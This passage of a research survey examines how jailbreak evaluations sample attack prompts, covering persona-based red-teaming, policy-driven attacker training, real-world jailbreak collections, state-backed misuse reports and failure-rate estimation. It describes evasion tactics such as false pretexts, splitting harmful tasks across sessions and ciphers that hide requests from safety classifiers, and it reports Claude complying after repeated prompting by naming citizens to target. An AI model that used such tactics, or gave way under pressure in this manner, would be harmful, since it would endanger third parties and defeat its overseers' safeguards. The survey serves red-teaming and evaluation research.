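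Two of the four handwritten personas, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, are labelled red-teaming experts, and their descriptions emphasise professional background and behaviour. The other two, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, are ordinary users described with details such as age, religion and wealth. The program can also invent a persona for each seed prompt, score how well it suits the prompt, and keep whichever of the old and new personas fits better.

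The first experiment used up to 150 HarmBench requests as seeds and GPT-4o as the attacker, target and judge. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) later extended it to six target models in *PersonaTeaming*. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | GPT-4o, 2025 | Average of six models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% |
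| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% |

Expert personas helped in both experiments. The fixed ordinary users slightly outperformed the baseline in 2025 but not in 2026, when the average included more models. The ordinary users mainly added variety. In the 2026 study, prompts from the invented users repeated each other's words less than prompts from any other condition.

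These results are useful for finding faults, but the 14.3% doesn't measure how often mothers at home succeed in jailbreaking a chatbot. The words that best distinguished that persona's successful prompts included "1920s", "prohibition era" and "great depression", which evidently carried over from a RainbowPlus attack style that sets requests in the past. Although the persona added the word "mom", much of what made the prompts work seems to have come from the original search.

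The historical revisionist persona raises the same problem. It had the highest success rate in both experiments, probably because it too moves requests into the past. It is hard to say whether the persona represents a type of attacker or just makes the search use one effective style more often.

Deng and colleagues (2025) state that they did not design the method to reproduce what people with these backgrounds would do. In the later study, 11 industry practitioners tried an interactive version, and one said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. The invented personas are also biased because the program selects them for how well they suit a harmful request. Users chosen this way would include far more people planning harm than any real population of users.

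By 2026 the researchers also explained the purpose of personas differently, writing that a persona's identity is "part of the test condition, not part of the threat model". On this view, the aim is to check whether a model is equally safe when the same request comes from, say, a rural retiree or a non-native speaker. That is sensible, but the method doesn't quite test it, because the rewriting changes the request along with the voice. One seed was a request for an argument that women are less intelligent than men. The strategist's version was a question about which studies a political campaign could interpret selectively, which calls for a different answer. A fair comparison would keep the request fixed and change only the phrasing.

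The practitioners' behaviour suggests another source of bias. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves, and people generally held back from harmful content when writing in the first person but were bolder when they invented someone else. One participant explained that writing "I" felt too close. So seeds that people write about themselves may understate what an attacker would be willing to ask for. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because the sample is small and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

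### Policies in place of examples

A tester can also drop the list of requests. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu and colleagues argue that no fixed list can cover every risk, and that a developer can train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it safer in general. They replace the list with written policies, each defining a class of unsafe content. Their 14 policies come from Llama Guard and cover areas such as violent crimes, privacy, defamation and elections.

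An attacker model, Gemma 3 27B, reads one policy and writes thousands of prompts that might lead to a violation. The target answers each prompt five times, and the prompt counts as successful only if the judge finds all five answers unsafe. A policy counts as covered if more than 10% of the prompts succeed, after the program removes those too similar to earlier successes.

Against Llama 3.1 8B, the basic version covered 9 of the 14 policies. Hu and colleagues then tried several ways to broaden the search. The last column shows the number of distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.

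| Version | Policies covered | Average success rate | Topics per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 |
| Told to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225 |
| Trained on its own successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained on its successes, near-copies removed | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 |

Hu and colleagues more than doubled their attacker's success rate by training it on its own successes, but this narrowed the range of topics. The successes act as a new seed pool, and their repetition restricts the search much as repetition in AdvBench does, though it was easier to remove. Dropping near-copies from the training examples nearly doubled the range of topics and lowered the success rate by only about four percentage points.

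Training can also help an attacker cover policies that are absent from its examples. The examples came only from the nine policies that the basic version had covered, yet the trained attacker covered four of the other five. With more than about 3,000 examples per policy, though, it did worse on the unfamiliar policies, apparently because it had learned tactics too specific to the familiar ones.

A written policy is still a prior because it determines which classes of harm the test covers, even though it no longer determines which requests matter. An attacker interested in something outside the 14 classes is not represented. The judge in these experiments, Llama Guard, applies the same 14 policies, so if a search found a harm that none of them describes, the judge would probably mark the response as safe and the researchers would not learn of it.

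Within each class, the typical violation depends on the attacker model. A policy on non-violent crime allows prompts about any kind of fraud, but Gemma will mostly write about the kinds that are common in its training data. Hu and colleagues tried four attacker models and found that all of them worked, with Gemma the most successful. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular attacker model, but four models trained on similar text could easily miss the same kinds of violation.

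The way the results are combined also contains a prior. The average weights each policy equally, so the elections policy counts as much as the one on weapons capable of mass casualties. Because of the 10% threshold, a search with the standard budget of 10,000 prompts could find 990 different successful attacks under the weapons policy and still record that policy as not covered.

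## What people who jailbreak models write

Testers need to know what real attackers write to judge whether a persona, a seed pool or a naturalness score reflects it. Researchers and companies have collected a fair amount of this writing since 2022, but the people who wrote it have little in common. Some trade jailbreaks online as a hobby, and some are ordinary users who are rude to a chatbot or ask it for something crude. Others work for criminal gangs or governments, and a few earn money by finding faults for the developer. Each group's writing is found in a different place, and every collection misses part of the group it describes.

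### Hobbyists and the prompts they share

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them that way or used a forum devoted to jailbreaking. The paper's title refers to DAN, an early prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character who can "do anything now" and need not follow OpenAI's rules.

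The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts, and they grew longer over the year. DAN and its close variants averaged 426 tokens. A later family, which added a fictitious developer mode and an instruction to make up answers when in doubt, averaged 934. Most jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story.

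Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one. Another 28 accounts posted jailbreaks over more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. If no two of them posted the same prompt, these 3.5% of accounts supplied about 18% of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. A tester who draws prompts at random from the collection therefore gives a few persistent enthusiasts much more weight than their share of the accounts.

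The collection also doesn't show how often people used a prompt. Somebody who copies DAN from Reddit and pastes it into ChatGPT leaves no trace on Reddit. The best substitute is how widely a prompt spread. Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreaks with similar wording and found that about nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, compared with seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger groups. The researchers suggest that prompts spread when they work, which is plausible, but people may also share a prompt because it is funny.

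Exact copies of old prompts make a poor test of a newer model. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. A model that looks safe when a tester replays a collection of old prompts could therefore look unsafe when a search uses the same collection as a seed pool.

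Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreaks from many of the same sites, so their study is only partly independent evidence. They sorted the prompts into five categories:

- disguised intent, such as a claim to be doing research or joking
- role play, with a persona or an imagined scene
- structured responses, where the prompt dictates the language, format or opening words of the reply
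- simulation of a different AI, such as one with special privileges
- mixtures of these

They also recruited 92 people with varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks. Participants often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. A test that represented only dedicated forum members would therefore have left out most of the people who could write a jailbreak at the time.

This study can't show whether attackers write natural text, because the researchers chose in advance to study only prompts that "appear natural and non-adversarial". They also dropped prompts that forum users had voted down, because a low rating suggested that a prompt didn't work. But in another part of the study, an AI assistant rewrote 766 failed prompts and got 729 of them to succeed, so some of the discarded prompts may have needed only a little rewriting.

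Collections of public posts also miss the prompts people keep private. Shen and colleagues followed one family of jailbreaks that took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Presumably some prompts never became public, and those could well be the ones their owners valued most.

Both studies are also dated. Only one website recorded which model each jailbreak was for, and about 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. The studies are good evidence of how enthusiasts wrote jailbreaks when a persona script often worked.

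### Ordinary conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines what people sent to chatbots rather than what they posted about chatbots. It covers 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Two collections of everyday chats, LMSYS and WildChat, supply 89% of the conversations. The rest includes ShareGPT and the records of two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

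The researchers couldn't read all 2.2 million conversations to find the jailbreaks, so they used software that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the model's side did too. About 5% of the conversations counted as attempts, successful or not.

They then drew a sample of 103,981 conversations, spread as evenly as they could over the six collections and the three labels. They compared the groups on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how well Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, could predict the text. For each measure they calculated an effect size called Cliff's delta:

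δ = P(a jailbreak scores higher than a normal conversation) − P(it scores lower)

A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.20 means a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen normal conversation 60% of the time and lower 40% of the time. The researchers treat a delta between -0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

The average delta over 36 comparisons was 0.016, but this makes the groups look more alike than they were because positive and negative values cancel out. Individual deltas included 0.20 for length and −0.18 for variety of vocabulary. Still, only three of the 36 exceeded 0.15 in either direction, all of them between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. These three may reflect a single difference, since the successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer and longer messages in this sample tended to score lower on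 the other two measures.

Creo and colleagues conclude that people who jailbreak models are "stuck" at about the complexity of normal conversation, and that developers can therefore expect to catch up with them. Their labels for jailbreak attempts and normal conversations are too crude to support this. The labels count a conversation as normal when someone politely claims to be a student and gets working malware, unless the software rates the exchange as toxic. They also count swearing at a chatbot for getting a sum wrong as a jailbreak attempt.

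Mistakes like these can hide a large difference. Suppose only one in five conversations labelled as jailbreaks really is one, and the other four resemble normal conversations. Suppose also that real jailbreaks score higher than normal conversations 80% of the time, which is a delta of 0.60. The measured delta would be a fifth of that, or 0.12, and the researchers would call it negligible. Nobody has measured the true proportion, so we can't tell from the study whether attackers write like everyone else or whether most of the conversations labelled as jailbreaks came from people who aren't attackers.

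The researchers ignored intent because it is hard to measure in such data and because, in their view, harm depends on what the model produces. This definition is sensible for counting offensive replies. The study shows that people who send toxic messages write text about as predictable as everyone else's, so a perplexity filter would hardly separate toxic messages from the rest.

When Creo and colleagues compared the collections, they found the largest differences between the two DEF CON events, with deltas of −0.45 for length and 0.39 for how well the text compresses. Both events drew participants from the same community of hackers. The tasks, rules or models probably changed between the events, and any of these could have affected the writing more than the type of person did. The researchers also read a sample of the DEF CON and ShareGPT conversations and found that in most of them, people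 were asking general questions or finding out what the system could do, not attempting jailbreaks.

These collections also depend on who was willing to appear in them. ShareGPT invited users to post their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", which favors the entertaining ones. A person planning a crime has good reason to avoid any service that publishes its users' chats.

### Criminals and state-backed groups

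Companies that run chatbots can see what criminals and spies type into them, and they publish some of these cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that the attacker had already broken into. Gemini refused until the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security enthusiasts break into practice systems. According to Google, the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks, for phishing and other tasks. An Iranian state-backed group claimed to be a student finishing a university project, or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity.

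Later editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describe similar excuses. The February 2026 edition quotes a Chinese state-backed group that introduced itself as a security researcher trying out a new tool. The May 2026 edition describes attackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while they looked for flaws in routers.

These pretexts fit the categories that Yu and colleagues drew up from forum posts, but the prompts are shorter and sound like a professional asking for help. The samples that Google prints run from part of a sentence to three sentences, whereas the hobbyists' scripts averaged 555 tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the capture-the-flag prompts would have been harmless if a real contestant had sent them. A naturalness score would be the same for both senders, since the words are the same.

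Many attackers don't need a pretext either. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the most common malicious use of language models "mirrors that of standard users" and consists of research and troubleshooting. In February it described malware that sends Gemini a fixed prompt asking for computer code, and judged that the prompt would be unlikely to look malicious to anyone who saw it out of context. A test that begins with requests the model normally refuses will miss these uses.

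Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, an Iranian attacker wanted phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, so at least some real attackers make requests as blunt as those in the benchmarks. The attacker had more success after breaking the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spreading them over small sessions. A group in Yemen writing rocket guidance software also split its work so that no single session revealed the purpose.

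Other attackers pursued the same request after Claude objected, sometimes by rewording it. A Russian-speaking operator who managed a propaganda radio station in the Central African Republic had Claude score the staff's articles for political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator renamed them in neutral terms and continued. An account that Anthropic links to Chinese security services asked for a report on how to suppress unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens to target. Anthropic also describes sessions in Persian and work in Chinese and Syrian Arabic, while the standard lists of harmful requests are in English.

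Splitting a task is harder to test than using a pretext, even if the test allows several messages per conversation, because the attacker can spread the requests across separate conversations. If the attacker asks for a login page in one conversation and a script that forwards form entries in another, neither reply fulfills a request for a phishing kit, so a judge that checks each reply separately will record no success. The judge would have to see all the conversations together and decide whether the pieces make a phishing kit.

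Some attackers respond to a refusal by switching to another model. Anthropic found an online platform for life scientists that got around its regional restrictions and sent a competitor's more permissive model the prompts Claude would refuse. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weaker models, which had fewer safeguards than the newest ones. For these people, one model's attack success rate matters less than whether they can reach any good enough model that will answer.

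A few attackers run searches of their own. Anthropic says that an AI company without authorised access to Claude tried to copy its private reasoning, which the service hides from users. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign. Google had reported an attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning with over 100,000 prompts. The aim was to train rival models, not to obtain dangerous instructions, but an attacker who can send this many requests works more like an automated search than like a hobbyist with a script.

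These reports are a poor basis for estimating how common each method is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. It also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this group includes only accounts that its automated safeguards or investigations detected. The reports probably underrepresent attackers whose messages look entirely routine and overrepresent careless ones, like the Iranian group that pasted its server's address and encryption key into Gemini.

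The companies mostly publish summaries and a few short samples rather than full prompts, so outside researchers can't calculate the perplexity of what these attackers wrote or use those prompts to build a reference distribution.

### Paid experts

Experts who attack models for money, or as their job, write yet another kind of jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 jailbreaks tested on Anthropic's models. Outsiders submitted 15 of them to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting faults. Another five came from red-teaming organisations, and the other eight came from papers or public posts.

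Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, including 14 of the 20 from the bounty programme and the red-teaming organisations. Some replace letters with emoji, runes or chess moves, and others scatter the request through computer code or the text of the US Constitution. Several also tell the model to encode its answer. The other nine include a fake government biosecurity drill and forged markers that make a single message look like a conversation.

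The experts probably used ciphers because of the defenses they faced. Anthropic protects its stronger models with classifiers, separate models that read the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. A persona script might get the main model to comply, but the classifier can still read the request. A cipher may hide the request from the classifier while the main model, which is more capable, decodes it.

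This tactic works only if the target model can decode the message and still reason well. Zhu and colleagues tested this with harmless biology questions. Under the 28 jailbreaks, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the most capable model they tested, lost 7.7% when they let it reason at length. More kinds of text can therefore work as attacks on better models. A tester who left out elaborate ciphers in 2023 because models couldn't read them would now need to include them.

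The expert prompts are also very long. On four of the five sets of questions, the typical jailbreak added about 1,300 to 2,200 tokens. On the fifth, which has long laboratory procedures to encode, it added nearly 16,000.

Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of each jailbreak under Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to have lower perplexity, with a rank correlation of −0.50. The longest ciphers turn letters into repetitive symbols that are individually easy to predict.

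Enciphered text can have a lower perplexity than ordinary English. Suppose a cipher replaces every letter with a character from an obscure alphabet, and the tokeniser splits each character into three tokens. After a few characters, the model can predict the first two tokens almost perfectly, because they are the same for the whole alphabet. Only the third token depends on the letter, and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. The average negative log-probability is (0 + 0 + 3.0)/3, or 1.0, so the perplexity is about 2.7, usually much lower than that of ordinary English.

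Measured by total log-likelihood, however, the cipher is much less likely than plain English. A 100-letter request scores about −300 in this cipher, while the same request in plain English might take 20 tokens at a perplexity of 20, for a total of about −60. An attack search that filters by perplexity could therefore readily accept the cipher, but one that weights prompts by total likelihood would almost never produce it.

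The most effective jailbreak on the list came from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for a string that gets a request past the classifier when placed in front of it. The Anthropic team ran the search and tested the results on three protected models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past the classifier, depending on the model. The next most effective jailbreak, the fake biosecurity drill, reached 84% on two of the models, and most of the other jailbreaks were near zero. Human experts wrote most of the jailbreaks on the list, but a tester who studied only those would have missed the most effective one.

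Zhu and colleagues picked the jailbreaks in the catalogue to cover a broad range of techniques, so the share that use ciphers (19 out of 28) doesn't show how often experts use them. Many of the entries also target safeguards against biological weapons. Bounty hunters write what the programme pays for, and in this one they faced classifiers. A programme that paid for getting a model to insult a customer would probably attract shorter and more ordinary prompts.

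### Which priors admit which attackers

The table below compares these kinds of text with three priors from earlier sections. The first is a preference for high total likelihood with a cut-off at −100, as in Lee and colleagues' final training stage. In practice, only prompts of a sentence or two can pass this cut-off. The second is a perplexity filter loose enough to accept nearly all ordinary text. The third is a seed pool of plain requests from AdvBench or HarmBench, which a language model rewrites.

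Only the entries marked "measured" come from direct tests. For hobbyists, these are the filter tests by Alon and Kamfonas and by Pratap and colleagues. The entry for toxic messages relies on the comparison by Creo and colleagues, which measured predictability but did not run a filter. The other entries are inferred from the length and style of the text.

| Who writes it, and what | Total likelihood, cut-off −100 | Loose perplexity filter | Pool of benchmark requests |
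|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists: long persona script | Excludes it | Admits it (measured) | Lacks it, though a pool of shared templates would contain it |
| Ordinary users: toxic message | Admits it if short | Admits it about as often as other messages (predictability measured) | Covers some of the topics, rarely the wording |
| Criminals and state-backed groups: technical request with a pretext | Excludes most beyond a sentence or two | Admits it, unless code or a poorly covered language raises the score | Contains blunt versions, and rewriting can easily add the pretext |
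| The same groups: harmless-looking tasks in separate sessions | Admits the short ones | Admits nearly all | Misses them, because each seed is a complete harmful request |
| Paid experts: request in a cipher, with instructions | Excludes it | Depends on the cipher; longer ones tend to have lower perplexity (tendency measured) | Very unlikely to lead to it |
| Automated search: machine-made string | Excludes it | Rejects most strings from searches that ignore the filter, but admits many from searches adapted to it (measured for GCG and PRS) | Supplies the request, but rewriting in sentences won't produce the string |

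## Failure rates and the population of prompts behind them

The number of harmful responses a company should expect after it releases a model depends partly on how often people send each kind of prompt. An attack search doesn't measure that, so the company couldn't estimate the number even from a test that included every attacker in the table above.

### Existence, budget and rate

A jailbreak test can support three kinds of claim. An existence claim is that some prompt makes the model produce forbidden output, and a single good example proves it. A budget claim is that an attacker with certain tools can find such a prompt within a certain number of attempts. A rate claim is that a certain share of the prompts in some population produce forbidden output. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, defines the rate as

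Pr [ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D

Here M(x) is the model's response to prompt x, and C equals 1 if the response has the property of interest. D is the reference distribution, the stated population of prompts, and the expression is undefined without it.

An attack success rate (ASR) supports a claim about what an attacker can achieve with a given search budget, not about how often a model fails in ordinary use. It is a share of the requests on a chosen list, whereas a company would want a share of the messages its users send. The search also chose its prompts because they seemed likely to work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such searches can find failures that are "too rare to ever come up in practice" and can miss common ones by looking at the wrong kind of prompt.

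The gap between a budget claim and a rate claim can be very large even without a jailbreak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 plain requests in StrongREJECT to five small models. They first generated one reply to each request by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 more at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 tries |
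|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, so it does not mean that three quarters of the model's replies are harmful.

With so many tries, the judge's mistakes also add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's rate was only 17.9%, so false alarms were probably rarer than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's replies, but some of the failures in the right-hand column could still be the judge's errors.

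Angell and colleagues also estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a single prompt with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and reweight its replies in the way described earlier for prompts. This can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But rewording a request, even with no intention of attacking the model, sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to other wordings of the same request.

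*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Both methods measure the randomness in a model's replies. Estimating a product's failure rate also requires knowing the mix of prompts that people send.

### A mixture of users and attackers

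Suppose 99.99% of the queries to a chatbot are ordinary and produce a harmful response once in 10 million times. The remaining 0.01% are attacks, and one in 100 succeeds. The overall failure rate is each group's share multiplied by its failure rate, added together:

0.9999 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000011

That is 1.1 failures per million queries. The table shows what to expect from 10 million queries.

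| Group | Queries | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 9,999,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Everyone | 10,000,000 | 1.1 in a million | 11 |

Attackers send one query in 10,000 and cause 91% of the failures. Even an accurate test on ordinary prompts would predict 1 failure in 10 million queries, but the actual number is 11. At a billion queries a day, the company would expect 100 harmful responses and get 1,100.

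Using an ASR as the failure rate for attacks would cause a much larger error in the other direction. Suppose a search tries hundreds of prompts per request and succeeds on 80% of requests. Applying 80% to the 1,000 attack queries would predict 800 failures instead of 10, because real attackers in this example succeed with one query in 100.

The failure rate depends as much on the attackers' share of traffic as on how often their attacks succeed. If a jailbreak forum doubled in size and attacks rose to 0.02% of queries, there would be 21 failures in 10 million queries instead of 11, even though the model had not changed.

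### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the share of its sampled replies that show the unwanted behaviour. A query with a small elicitation probability can pass an ordinary test, which samples only one reply or a few.

From the elicitation probabilities of n queries, they calculate three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour if each gets a single reply:

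1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the example of users and attackers, the aggregate risk over a million queries is about 67%, even though each query fails rarely, if at all.

To forecast the worst-query risk in a larger deployment, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that among the highest scores

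ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On this line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Two more tenfold increases take it to 3.07 and then 2.05, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

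For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

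Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

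Most of these forecasts estimate the probability of one exact sentence, which can be tiny. In a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They hope past usage or a small beta test will be representative, but acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

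In the example of users and attackers, a forecast from ordinary queries would extend the wrong line, because the ten highest scores would come from people who weren't attacking. A sample from the right population could fail in the same way. A random sample of 1,000 queries from the mixture has less than a 10% chance of containing an attack. Getting ten attacks, enough for the ten points that the method uses, would take a sample of about 100,000. Jones and colleagues also warn that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

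The same forecasts can also guide how a tester spends a budget. The researchers imagined a tester choosing between many attack prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

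### A population built from random numbers

A tester can define a population of prompts mathematically instead of sampling what people send. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with a method called RARETRAP. It uses a second language model, the surrogate, which represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space.

1. The program draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution.
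2. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the surrogate's space, spread out roughly as the surrogate's own tokens are.
3. The program replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt.
4. The target model answers, and the program scores how severe the behaviour is.

The distribution of the random numbers is known, so every prompt has a well-defined probability. The formula doesn't require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, and most of the prompts are presumably gibberish. Eshra and colleagues look for wasteful behaviour rather than harmful content, specifically replies that are at least 20,000 tokens long or that repeat themselves almost entirely.

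RARETRAP measures rare behaviour with few queries by approaching it in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the program first sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies, all at least 878 tokens long. It then made small changes to the random numbers behind those prompts, rejecting any change that took the reply below 878 tokens. In the resulting set of 1,000, the longest tenth of replies had at least 1,719 tokens. After another round, the cut-off for the longest tenth was 8,118 tokens. In the last set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000.

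The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 queries. Plain random sampling would have produced about one such reply in that many queries. Eshra and colleagues found that four other estimates agreed with plain sampling, but they do not claim that estimates far below the range of those checks are accurate.

Changing the surrogate changes the population of prompts, and therefore the estimates. In the table, "own" means the target served as its own surrogate.

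| Target | Behaviour | Estimate with one surrogate | Estimate with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Very long reply | 54.5% (own) | 0.93% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Mistral-7B | Very long reply | 1.9% (own) | 9.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Qwen3-14B | Very long reply | 0.33% (own) | 0.39% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Repetition | 5.7% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.61% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | 5.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.088% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

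The estimate for Nemotron-Nano changed by a factor of 59. The formula matters as well as the surrogate. When Eshra and colleagues still used Nemotron-Nano as its own surrogate but switched to a simpler formula that ignores how its tokens are spread out, the median reply fell from the limit of about 20,000 tokens to 592.

Eshra and colleagues warn readers to treat the probabilities as controlled measurements, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". They argue that a fixed surrogate still allows fair comparisons between models, because every model faces the same prompts. This is true for any one surrogate, but the last two rows of the table show that the result can depend on which surrogate is used. The two targets repeat themselves about equally often when the surrogate is Qwen3-0.6B, but one does so seven times as often as the other when it is Qwen2.5-0.5B.

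The researchers also argue that a well-behaved model should rarely misbehave under any such distribution. This is a reasonable standard for runaway replies, which no prompt should cause. It would be harder to apply to jailbreaks, because 40 random tokens will hardly ever form a harmful request.

### Categories of ordinary queries

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) study queries closer to what people send. They search for whole categories of query, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, in which a model often breaks one of its developer's principles. A failure across a whole category is more likely to recur in real use than one that needs an exact string.

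One model, trained on public collections such as WildChat, proposes categories, and another writes realistic queries for each. The target answers them, and a third model scores how badly each answer violates a principle. A filter identifies queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, because the researchers want failures that would surprise an innocent user.

The researchers tried two ways of searching. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories, but doesn't train the model that writes the queries, so that the queries stay natural. The other keeps a pool of the queries that have produced the worst answers, asks a strong language model what they have in common, and tests new queries with those features. The researchers compared both with drawing categories at random from the natural distribution, which they liken to simulating a deployment. Across seven models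 and 12 principles, both searches found categories with worse answers than random drawing did, using the same number of queries.

Some of the failures come from odd combinations of prompt features. Models were far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. Neither the language nor the format is suspicious, and a person writing test prompts by hand would probably not think to combine them.

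Finding a category of prompts that cause failures shows only that such failures exist, though it is more useful than finding a single prompt. A category's contribution to the overall failure rate is its share of traffic multiplied by its violation rate, but the search ranks categories by how badly the answers violate the principle. Suppose a model fails on 60% of queries in a category that makes up one query in 100 million, and on 5% of queries in a category that makes up one in 10,000. In a billion queries, the first category produces 6 failures and the second 5,000, but the search would probably rank the first higher. A developer that can access its own traffic could correct the ranking by counting the queries in each category.

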